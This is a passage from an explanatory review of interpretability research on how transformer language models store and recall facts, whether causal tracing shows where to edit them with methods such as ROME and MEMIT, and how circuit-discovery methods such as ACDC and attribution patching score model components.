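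Geva and colleagues call this process enrichment, and it depends mainly on the early MLPs. Setting ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero cut the share of related words by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. This supports Meng and colleagues' claim about the role of MLPs and extends it to lower layers. However, the measure counts associated words rather than true facts, so the list for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, includes "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta".

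The last step is extraction. In 68.2% of prompts, at least one attention layer wrote an update to the last position whose top-scoring token was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector before an attention layer put it first, so the attention layers were not simply copying that vector's top item.

Some attention heads seem to store facts themselves. In 30.2% of these extraction events in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, the weights of some head mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer. In GPT-2 XL these mappings were spread over 150 heads. If this is right, facts aren't stored only in MLPs, contrary to what the localised hypothesis implies. But the analysis is approximate because it applied the heads' weights to raw token embeddings, whereas the heads receive enriched vectors when the model runs.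 The logit lens is also only a rough guide to what a vector contains, especially in early layers.

### Answers that add up

In Geva and colleagues' account, the last position uses the relation to pick one attribute of the subject. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found a less orderly process in the open model Pythia 2.8B. They used 106 prompts covering ten relations. Because the final vector is a sum, they could calculate how much each component directly adds to each token's logit. They also split each attention head's contribution by the tokens it came from.

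Four kinds of component contributed to the answer. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", they work like this:

| Component | Source of its contribution | Tokens it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | "The Colosseum" | Attributes of the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome" |
| Relation heads | "is in the country of" | Countries in general, such as "Italy" and "Spain" |
| Mixed heads | Both | Both groups, with extra weight on "Italy" |
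| MLPs at the last token | The vector at that position | Countries in general |

"Italy" scores highest because all four contribute to it. Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the principle with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6 by adding the outputs of two circuits, neither of which could do the task alone. One circuit adds 1 to the logit for "true" if the number is even, and the other adds 1 if it is divisible by 3. The logit for "false" is always 1.5. For 12, the logit for "true" is 2, so the model answers "true". For 8 or 9, it is only 1, so the model answers "false".

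The model's next-best predictions also fit this account. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, the three highest-scoring tokens were "France", "Belgium" and "Paris". "Belgium" fits only the relation and "Paris" only the subject. Some subject heads have the same effect whatever the relation is. One still raises the logit of "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

Causal tracing would largely miss the relation heads. It adds noise only to the subject, on which these heads hardly depend in Pythia 2.8B, so restoring them would change little even though they add directly to the right answer. (Preliminary results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject.)

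Chughtai and colleagues did not measure how much each mechanism matters, and they describe the boundaries between types of head as somewhat arbitrary. Their prompts mostly cover simple categories such as sports, countries and cities.

### Inside the lookup

None of this explains how MLPs turn a name into facts. In 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to work that out for a narrow case, the sports that athletes play. They also used Pythia 2.8B, and reduced the relevant part of the model to five MLP layers (2 to 6). The input was the sum of a vector for the athlete's first name and one for the surname, and the output indicated baseball, basketball or American football. This reduced model was right for 86% of athletes in a filtered set.

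The task is hard to do with sums alone. Any linear function $f$ of the two name vectors satisfies

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

A linear lookup that gave high scores to the two real basketball players would also have to give high scores to the invented names. The MLPs' nonlinear functions must therefore detect particular combinations of first name and surname.

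The team's simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons each detect such combinations and directly add everything the model has learned about the athlete. They tested three of its predictions, and all three failed:

- If each neuron worked directly from the name, the five MLP layers would not need one another's outputs. But cutting the connections between them harmed performance, especially the connections from layer 2.
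- The same neurons should matter for every fact about a person. Across nine facts about Michael Jordan, a neuron's importance for one fact generally said little about its importance for another.
- The neurons that feed the answer should do the combining themselves. In the median case, only about 23% of the combining effect arose in the neuron's own nonlinear function, and the rest came from earlier layers.

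They then considered a two-stage process in which the first layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code and later layers look up the code. In its pure form, this hypothesis predicts that a probe could not read the sport during the scrambling stage. But probe accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger rise between layers 4 and 5. The MLPs also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, although scrambling alone should not depend on whether a name is known. They did not rule out a partial version of the hypothesis, mainly because it is hard to disprove.

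One neuron in layer 5 was more active for baseball players, and ablating it raised the model's prediction error on them from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responded to "External" in Wikipedia's "External links". The team judged that they had "mostly failed" to reverse-engineer the lookup. Their results suggest that even if tracing finds the right group of layers, a given fact may not reside in any single layer or neuron within it.

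Researchers have not settled the question since. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, still describe the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear. They build MLPs that store chosen facts rather than analysing trained ones.

### Do other models recall facts the same way?

Meng and colleagues also traced GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). Both had an early and a late site, but attention in the first layers at the last subject token played a larger part than in GPT-2 XL. The researchers suggest that attention may store more of the facts in these models, or that it may have to gather the subject's name within a layer or two because the models have fewer layers.

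In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) used 100 facts to trace 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLPs at the last subject token had the largest effect, as expected. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, restoring early attention had a larger effect than restoring the MLPs. A DeepSeek model built on Qwen showed the same pattern, while one built on Llama behaved like Llama.

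They then repeated the freezing experiment on the layers where each component's effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored effect disappeared.

| Model | Attention frozen | MLP frozen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, Qwen depends on its MLPs as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates the role of attention, because information can reach the same place by other routes. In a third experiment, they set five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's top tokens were related to the subject. Removing early attention in Qwen lowered this count substantially. They conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers.

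The evidence does not establish the conclusion about storage, because early attention might only prepare the subject's vector before the MLPs look up the facts. In that case, restoring attention would help recall, removing it would hurt, and freezing the MLPs would remove the benefit of restoring it. Choe and colleagues observed all three. Any such preparation must involve more than joining the parts of a name, because the Qwen pattern persisted with single-token subjects. They also compared the models' MLP sizes, numbers of attention heads, types of attention and vocabularies, but none of these explained the difference between the models.

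Park and Jo (2026) traced Qwen 2.5 7B in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* and also found that early attention contributes, but less than the early MLPs. Choe and colleagues, who studied a wider set of Qwen models, describe both components as contributing. So early attention seems to matter more in Qwen than in GPT-2 XL, but there is little reason to think it replaces the MLPs.

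Park and Jo mainly studied a different kind of model, the masked diffusion model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the context on both sides. Every position therefore has access to the subject's whole name. This removes one obvious explanation for the early site, that the last subject token is the first position with that access.

Park and Jo found the early MLP site at the last subject token in both of their main diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream. Dream might have inherited it, since its developers started from Qwen 2.5's weights, but LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch. The peaks were weaker and more spread out than in comparable ordinary models, even when Park and Jo compared facts that the models predicted with similar confidence.

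The early site may hold only part of a fact. In *PRISM Edit*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) traced 500 facts that change over time, such as who is president of the United States, in Llama 3 8B. When they added noise to the subject, restoring the MLP in layer 4 at the last subject token raised the answer's probability by 55 percentage points. When they added noise to the date instead, restoring the early MLPs at the same token had almost no effect.

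Attention carried the date to the last position by a separate route from the subject. Its effect was largest at layer 10, before the subject's information arrived around layer 16. The early MLPs thus supply information about the subject that fits more than one answer, and later layers use the date to select one. This agrees with Geva and colleagues' account, in which the model adds information to its representation of the subject before it selects an attribute.

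Mixture-of-experts models replace the single MLP in each layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, investigated whether a layer's effect comes from one expert. They studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per layer, and Mixtral 8x7B, which uses 2 of 8. For each model, they chose a layer and an expert using 128 facts, then tested that choice on 128 others.

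In Qwen3, restoring the whole expert block in layer 44 raised the logit difference between the right and wrong answers by 0.90. Restoring only expert 69's contribution raised it by 0.46, which is 51% of the whole block's effect and 0.40 more than the average for the layer's other active experts. Inserting this expert's contribution from a different fact slightly lowered the logit difference, so the benefit was specific to the fact. But the right answer never became the model's top prediction.

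In Mixtral, the selected expert did worse than the other active expert. But the pair the router chose did better than random pairs, so the effect came from the two experts together.

Lu and colleagues added noise to the subject but restored experts only at the last token of the prompt. Their results therefore concern a late stage of recall and don't show whether mixture-of-experts models have the early site. Lu and colleagues also state that the effects they measured do not identify where knowledge is stored.

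### One fact, several layers

If a trace finds the layer that recalls a fact, it should find roughly the same layer when the prompt is reworded. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, a paper about a tool for exploring such methods, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) tested this on GPT-2 XL with prompts that the model completes with "Paris" or "Seattle".

| Prompt | Traced layer |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
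| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

In both Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" was already among the ten highest-scoring tokens by layer 3. Benz and colleagues attributed this early ranking to an association between "downtown" and "Seattle", because it disappeared when they moved "downtown" to an earlier part of the sentence. The model may therefore have more than one source for the answer, although the trace points to only one layer.

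They tested only a few prompts, and the traced layers do fall in the same broad region. They conclude that causal tracing may be unable to localise a fact to a single layer. This is compatible with Meng and colleagues' experiments, in which restoring a single MLP layer had almost no effect.

The first and third Eiffel Tower prompts both begin with "The Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2 XL, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so the clean activations at "Tower" are the same for both prompts. Any lookup at that token must therefore happen in the same layers. If both peaks are at that token, the shift from layer 16 to layer 20 can only come from the random noise or from how the model uses the result when processing the rest of the prompt.

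## Does the traced location tell us where to edit a fact?

If a middle MLP stores the link between the Space Needle and Seattle, the right change to its weights should make the model place the Space Needle in Paris. Meng and colleagues made many such edits that worked well, and took this as confirmation of the traced location. Later experiments showed that edits also work at layers where tracing finds little effect.

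### An MLP matrix as a memory

Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix of an MLP, $W$, as a memory. They call its input vector a key, $k$, and its output a value, $v = Wk$. One matrix can store many key-value pairs. If the keys are perpendicular and have length 1, then $W = v_1k_1^\top + v_2k_2^\top + \dots$ returns exactly $v_1$ when given $k_1$, because every other term is multiplied by zero. If the keys are not perpendicular, the memory returns a blend of values.

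Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), writes one new pair into this memory:

1. Choose the key. ROME runs the model on 50 short random texts that end with the subject, and averages the vectors that enter $W$ at the subject's last token.
2. Choose the value. Gradient descent searches for an MLP output at that token that makes the model predict "Paris". A penalty keeps the predictions for "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the model doesn't change its mind about what kind of thing the Space Needle is.
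3. Change $W$ so that the new key $k_*$ returns the new value $v_*$, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the value the researcher wants minus the value the layer currently returns. The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which directions are common among the layer's keys. The update is called rank-one because it is a single column multiplied by a single row.

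For a small example, let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, the key $(1,0)$ and the new value $(0,2)$. The layer currently returns $(1,0)$ for this key, so $\Lambda = (-1,2)$ and

$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The edited key now returns $(0,2)$, and the perpendicular key $(0,1)$ still returns $(0,1)$. But the key $(0.6,0.8)$, which used to return itself, now also returns $(0,2)$, because its overlap with the edited key is 0.6 and it receives 0.6 of the change. If that key belonged to a similar landmark, the edit would have changed the output for that landmark too.

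The matrix $C$ can reduce such leaks. If it were computed from just the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$, the update would not change the output for $(0.6,0.8)$, but the output for $(0,1)$ would become $(0.75,-0.5)$. A real layer handles far more keys than it has dimensions, so no update can avoid changing the output for some of the other keys.

In *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of damage in a small model trained on facts about 2,048 invented entities arranged in rings. The model's representations formed rings too. Editing one fact distorted the representations of other entities, and the distortion grew with the distance between the old and new answers on the ring. The researchers found similar distortions in Llama and Mamba models after editing facts about the days of the week.

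Some ROME edits ruin the whole model. When Benz and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to place China in Antarctica, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose about fiftyfold. Such collapses occur when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt. In these cases the denominator of $\Lambda$ was about a thousand times smaller than usual, which made the update about a thousand times larger. A corrected version, R-ROME, avoids the problem by using the averaged key throughout the formula.

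### Results on CounterFact

Meng and colleagues compiled CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records, to test edits on facts that would not have appeared in a model's training data. Each record contains a true fact, a false replacement for its object, two paraphrases of the prompt and ten prompts about neighbouring subjects that share the original answer. For the Space Needle, a neighbour would be another place in Seattle.

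Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. The paraphrase score measures the same thing on reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is the share of neighbouring prompts on which the old answer, which is still correct there, remains ahead. These are the results for 7,500 records on GPT-2 XL:

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
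|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Ordinary fine-tuning also changed the model's answers about neighbouring subjects, while limited fine-tuning often failed on paraphrases. ROME largely avoided both problems. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model credited him with inventing the first vaccine. It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy and astrophysics, which was close to its answer before the edit.

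Knowledge neurons are individual MLP neurons that Damai Dai and colleagues linked to particular facts using gradients. Editing these neurons' weights barely changed the model's answers. The editing procedure therefore worked poorly, but the neurons may still help express the facts. Dai and colleagues had supported that claim by amplifying and suppressing the neurons' activations.

The scores count only which answer ranks higher, not by how much. ROME put the new answer ahead by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the original prompts, but by 62.7 points on paraphrases. Its edits also work in only one direction. Changing what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in" doesn't change what it predicts after "The iconic landmark in Seattle is".

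Meng and colleagues then applied ROME at different layers and token positions. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalised best at layer 18, close to the traced peaks at layers 15 and 17. They concluded that they understood where and how the model stores facts. They reasoned that if MLPs did not act as key-value memories, writing a single key-value pair into one layer should not produce a change that carries over to paraphrases but leaves facts about related subjects intact.

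A follow-up, MEMIT, extends the method to thousands of facts at once by solving for a batch of keys and values and spreading the change over several consecutive layers. It again relies on causal tracing to choose the layers. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) notes that MEMIT has no term that explicitly protects what the model already gets right, and that repeated use causes unrelated behaviour to drift.

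### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

The match between tracing and editing in GPT-2 XL is between averages across facts. Middle layers could be best on average for both even if tracing a particular fact doesn't help predict where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares the two fact by fact.

They used 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J answers correctly. For each fact, they restored MLP outputs five layers at a time and took the largest effect at any token as the tracing effect for the middle layer. They then edited the fact with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers in turn, and calculated a rewrite score for each edit:

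$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the new answer. An edit that raises it from 2% to 98% scores 0.96/0.98, or about 98%.

In GPT-J, the size of the tracing effect at a layer was a poor guide to whether editing a fact there would work. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Edits within the range that ROME and MEMIT normally target usually succeed, even though the tracing effect for many facts was largest outside it, at layers 1–3 or 16–20.

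Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in rewrite scores could be explained by the choice of layer and by the tracing effect. The choice of layer explained 94.7% and the tracing effect alone 1.6%. Adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so much of the 94.7% probably reflects the failure of edits at that one layer. With scores so close to the maximum elsewhere, tracing had little variation left to explain. But the near-perfect scores can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also found no useful relationship when they scored paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, used a different dataset, switched to GPT-2 XL, or measured the tracing effect only at the last subject token.

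### Making editing more like tracing

Inserting a false answer is a different task from restoring a true one, so Hase and colleagues tried four other editing problems. In their example, the prompt is "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the true answer is "Spain", and the standard edit inserts "Sweden".

| Editing problem | Subject in the prompt | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
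| Error Injection (standard) | Intact | Make "Sweden" more likely |
| Tracing Reversal | Intact | Make the answer from the corrupted run more likely |
| Fact Erasure | Intact | Make "Spain" less likely |
| Fact Amplification | Intact | Make "Spain" more likely |
| Fact Forcing | Noisy | Make "Spain" more likely |

They attempted each problem with ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning of one layer or five. Averaged over all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success, leaving much more for tracing to explain than with ROME on the standard problem. The tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points, and it added very little even for Fact Erasure, where knowing a fact's location ought to help. Matching the five edited layers to the five restored ones made no difference.

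Tracing helped most clearly in Fact Forcing with fine-tuning, where it added a statistically significant gain of about 3 points, compared with 1.5 in the other experiments. Hase and colleagues attribute this gain to the noisy subject, because the other problems varied the target and the direction of the change without producing it. But even here, always picking an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the trace to choose one.

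### Are tracing and editing different questions?

Hase and colleagues suggest that causal tracing shows which activations carry a fact while the model processes a prompt, whereas editing depends on where a change to the weights can best alter the answer. A trace may therefore locate the fact correctly and still not show where to edit. But if these are separate questions, a successful edit with ROME can't support the tracing result.

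The difference between the two questions also explains only part of the mismatch. Fact Forcing uses the same noisy input as causal tracing and also aims to recover the true answer, yet tracing results were still weakly related to editing success. The remaining difference, which may well be the important one, is that tracing restores activations while an edit changes weights.

Averaged traces may still be of some use for editing. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited facts at every layer of GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, and compared the best layer for each fact with the single layer that worked best across a dataset. On CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, rewrite accuracy was 98.7% with the single layer and 100% with the best layer for each fact. On WikiBio, a benchmark with longer texts, it was 82.6% with the single layer and 89.0% with the best layer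 for each fact, but only 68.9% with a layer chosen by causal tracing.

The best fixed layer depended much more on the model than on the dataset. Datta and colleagues propose a way to find it with less computation, by comparing how the old and new answers would each change a layer's weights. On WikiBio this method reached 74.8%, better than tracing but worse than the best fixed layer. Tracing did better than choosing layers at random.

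Park and Jo found the same partial agreement in masked diffusion models. Edits worked best at the last subject token and in early-to-middle layers, a range that only partly overlapped with the traced site, so they chose their edit layers by trying them. Many researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit. *Moir* (2026) uses it to choose a block of layers in each of six models, and reports that the tracing peak in a Qwen3 model moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces formulas to layers 2–4 of GPT-J and particular instances of the same rules to layers 13–15, and edits the two groups separately.

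### Replacing a fact or overriding it

Edits can succeed at layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. To explain this, Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer might override what several others contribute. This fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle MLP could hold any fact equally well, but it makes a successful edit weak evidence about which layer stored the fact. Hase and colleagues also note a problem with their explanation. Swapping layers around can badly damage a transformer, which suggests that it matters where information enters the stream.

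Observations of edited models suggest that edits override the original fact rather than replace it. Benz and colleagues used ROME at layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace from South Africa to Germany, then tracked the highest-scoring tokens at each layer. Before the edit, the first token hinting at South Africa entered the top ten at layer 39, and "South" ranked first at layer 42. After the edit, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. If the edit had replaced one stored answer with another, the new answer should have emerged at about the same depth as the old one. This is only one example, but larger studies also suggest that the original fact survives.

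*One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues that ROME and MEMIT work largely by making the model attend too much to the edited subject, which suppresses the old fact without removing it. A single sparse mask, which disables selected parts of the network, undid more than 80% of the edits it was trained on and 70% of unseen edits. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (2026) recovered original answers from MEMIT-edited models by adding a prefix to the prompt. With the prefix, the edit contributed less and support for the original answer grew again in the later layers.

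Edited models may not have actually learned the new fact. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested them with negated questions, for which the inserted answer should be wrong. It concludes that most of editing's apparent success came from shortcuts that don't depend on the question's meaning.

### Does another kind of localisation help?

A better way of locating facts might still lead to better edits. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that causal tracing tends to find the components that turn a fact into an answer, so editing them leaves the fact available by other routes. They instead edited the MLPs that look the fact up. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they chose the MLPs in the layers where a probe's accuracy at reading the sport rose quickly. For CounterFact, they used path patching to find the MLPs that most affect the answer through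 the components that extract it.

The researchers fine-tuned only the selected components of Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B to make the models assign the wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes. The lookup edits carried over better to multiple-choice questions, where the models chose the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than with the other edits.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the old facts remained in the edited models. They retrained the models on the true sports of half the athletes, then asked about the other half. After edits guided by causal tracing, the models recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten facts, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. Using probes, the researchers could also still read almost every athlete's original sport from the early layers after the tracing-guided edits.

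This supports Hase and colleagues on causal tracing, since edits guided by tracing often did no better than fine-tuning the whole model, but it counts against the broader conclusion that localisation is useless for editing. But when Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every athlete who played a given sport, such as basketball, most methods performed about equally well. The relearning test was informative only for the smaller sets of athletes, because the CounterFact facts proved too hard to relearn after any of the edits. Guo and colleagues also used probes to choose the sports layers, so the lower probe accuracy after editing those layers is partly expected.

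The evidence on unlearning is also mixed. *LACUNA* (2026) cites work from 2025 that found that success in unlearning and editing did not depend causally on targeting the parameters that localisation methods select. Researchers usually can't check whether these methods select the right parameters, because nobody knows which parameters hold a fact. *LACUNA* addresses this by fixing where a model will store certain information before training the model on it.

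### How strong is the evidence from a successful edit?

To show that an edit's location matters, a researcher has to compare the edit with equally well-designed edits elsewhere. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, made this comparison for truthfulness, a behaviour rather than a fact. They started from an existing method that uses probes to select 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca 7B. The method then adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output to make answers more truthful. The edit worked much better at the selected heads than at 16 random ones ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), which looks like good evidence that truthfulness is localised there.

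However, the method uses the same activations to choose the heads and to compute the added vectors, so a head where the probe is inaccurate will also get a poor vector. Wang and Veitch therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. Trained edits at the 16 selected heads were about as good as fine-tuning the corresponding weights in every head, but so were trained edits at random sets of 16 heads.

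Sixteen heads might give the training too much freedom, so the researchers also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five of these each worked alone, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The heads chosen by probes kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice scores, which measure the probabilities the model assigns to given answers rather than what it writes.

Wang and Veitch conclude that a successful edit shows only that editing that location can change the behaviour. Anyone who wanted to monitor truthfulness by watching a few heads would need to show that those heads are unique, or at least necessary. Their experiment concerns attention heads and a broad behaviour, so it doesn't refute the claim that MLPs store facts. But the same worry applies to ROME, which uses gradient descent to find the value it inserts. That value may make the model answer "Paris" even if the edited layer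 never stored "Seattle".

Even when an edit succeeds, the model may not use the new fact in its reasoning. In *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, Niu (2026) trained small models on invented facts and on questions that combine two of them. The test was like changing a person's employer and then asking which city their employer is based in. In an ordinary transformer, direct edits always succeeded, but answers to two-step questions reflected the edit in at most 3% of cases. In models with a separate memory that later computation reads again, these answers reflected the edit in 71% to 96% of cases. Niu had located the most effective site for each edit in both kinds of model, so finding a place where an edit works was not enough to change the fact everywhere the model used it.

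## How can every component be scored without running the model millions of times?

Activation patching takes one run of the model for each component and each pair of prompts. That is manageable for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, but researchers often want to test single neurons or the connections between components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 such connections in GPT-2 small. In Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, one prompt of 1,024 tokens produces 2.7 billion neuron activations (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024, *AtP*), so patching each one would take 2.7 billion runs for a single pair of prompts.

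Researchers have responded by automating the search for a circuit, and by estimating the effects of patching from gradients.

### Pruning one connection at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated a search that researchers had been doing by hand. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), starts with every connection in place and works backwards from the model's output. At each component, it takes the incoming connections in turn:

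1. Replace the value that passes along the connection with its value from the corrupted run.
2. Measure how much further the output has moved from the full model's prediction. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero only if they are identical.
3. If the divergence rises by less than a chosen threshold, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise, put it back.

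One test used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small tends to complete with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand. On the IOI task, it kept nine attention heads, all among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

ACDC is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a removal. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer, ACDC discards the one it tests first and keeps the other.

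ACDC is also sensitive to its settings. It found the negative name mover heads in the IOI circuit only when the threshold was very low, and then it kept 443 connections, including some from heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified. Conmy and colleagues scored how well ACDC recovered hand-found circuits, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. On the task with years, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.46 when they replaced the KL divergence with the task's own measure of success.

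ACDC has to run the model for each connection between components. Because every component can feed every later one, the number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of components. One ACDC search on the IOI task took eight minutes on a single A100 chip, using 50 prompts and a simplified graph, but some larger searches took several hours.

### One backward pass for every component

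Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching as a much cheaper substitute. Let $M(a)$ be the logit difference on the clean prompt as a function of one component's activation $a$, and let $a'$ be that component's activation on the corrupted prompt. The exact effect of the patch is $M(a') - M(a)$. A first-order Taylor expansion treats $M$ as a straight line near $a$:

$$M(a') - M(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

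Suppose a component's activation is $(1, 2)$ on the clean prompt and $(0, 4)$ on the corrupted one, and the gradient is $(3, -0.5)$. The estimated effect is $(-1)(3) + (2)(-0.5) = -4$, so the patch should lower the logit difference by 4.

Running the model once on each prompt gives $a$ and $a'$ for every component. A backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, then gives $\partial M/\partial a$ for every component at once. Scoring all the components therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many components there are.

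*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) extended the method to connections. A component's input is the sum of what its incoming connections carry, so adding a vector to any one of them adds the same vector to the input. All the connections into a component therefore share one gradient, and a single backward pass still provides all the gradients needed. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores every connection and keeps those with the largest absolute scores.

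EAP recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, even though its scores were poor estimates of the effects measured by exact patching. In a small four-layer model that completes Python documentation, the $R^2$ between the two sets of scores was only 0.27, and Syed and colleagues judged that EAP overestimated effects by about a factor of two. Rough scores can still separate important connections from unimportant ones. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that the hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard for comparison. They recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining connections, which worked better than EAP alone on the documentation task.

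### When the slope is misleading

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but patching can make a large one. Suppose the output is $\min(a, 1)$ and a patch lowers $a$ from 3 to 0. The output falls from 1 to 0, so the true effect is −1. But the function is flat at $a = 3$, so the gradient is 0 and attribution patching estimates no effect. If the patch instead raises $a$ from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 and the estimate is 3, three times the true effect.

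This problem is called saturation. It is common in attention, because a head that already puts nearly all its attention on one token barely responds to a small change in its scores, even though a large change could move its attention elsewhere.

Attribution patching scores every component as irrelevant if the effect of a patch is measured by the KL divergence from the clean output. This divergence is zero when nothing has been patched and can't go below zero, so its gradient at the clean activations is zero for every component.

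Integrated gradients, a 2017 method for finding which inputs matter to a prediction, averages the gradient over points between the two values. In the example above, with ten points from $a = 0$ to $a = 2.7$ in steps of 0.3, the gradient is 1 at the first four and 0 at the other six. The average is therefore 0.4, and the estimate is $-3 \times 0.4 = -1.2$. With 100 evenly spaced points, the estimate is −1.02, and it approaches −1 as the number of points grows.

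Hanna and colleagues combined this idea with EAP to make EAP-IG. They blend the input embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, run the model on each blend and average the gradients. Five blends were enough in their experiments, so the method takes about five times as much computation as EAP. But the guarantee in the one-variable example doesn't apply, because blending the inputs changes every component at once, whereas a patch changes one component and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Changing each component's own activation step by step would be closer to patching, but it requires separate runs for different layers.

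### Better scores or better circuits?

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP, EAP-IG and exact patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They measured each circuit's faithfulness instead of counting how many parts matched a hand-found circuit. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections. EAP had scored the connection from the input embeddings to the first MLP too low, and many of the heads it selected had no incoming connections in the circuit. EAP-IG avoided this failure, and its circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task.

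EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with exact patching on all six tasks, and EAP's correlation was always lower. However, EAP-IG's total error was not consistently smaller, and EAP ranked the full set of connections more accurately. EAP-IG was better at ranking the top 50 or so connections, which matter most for a small circuit.

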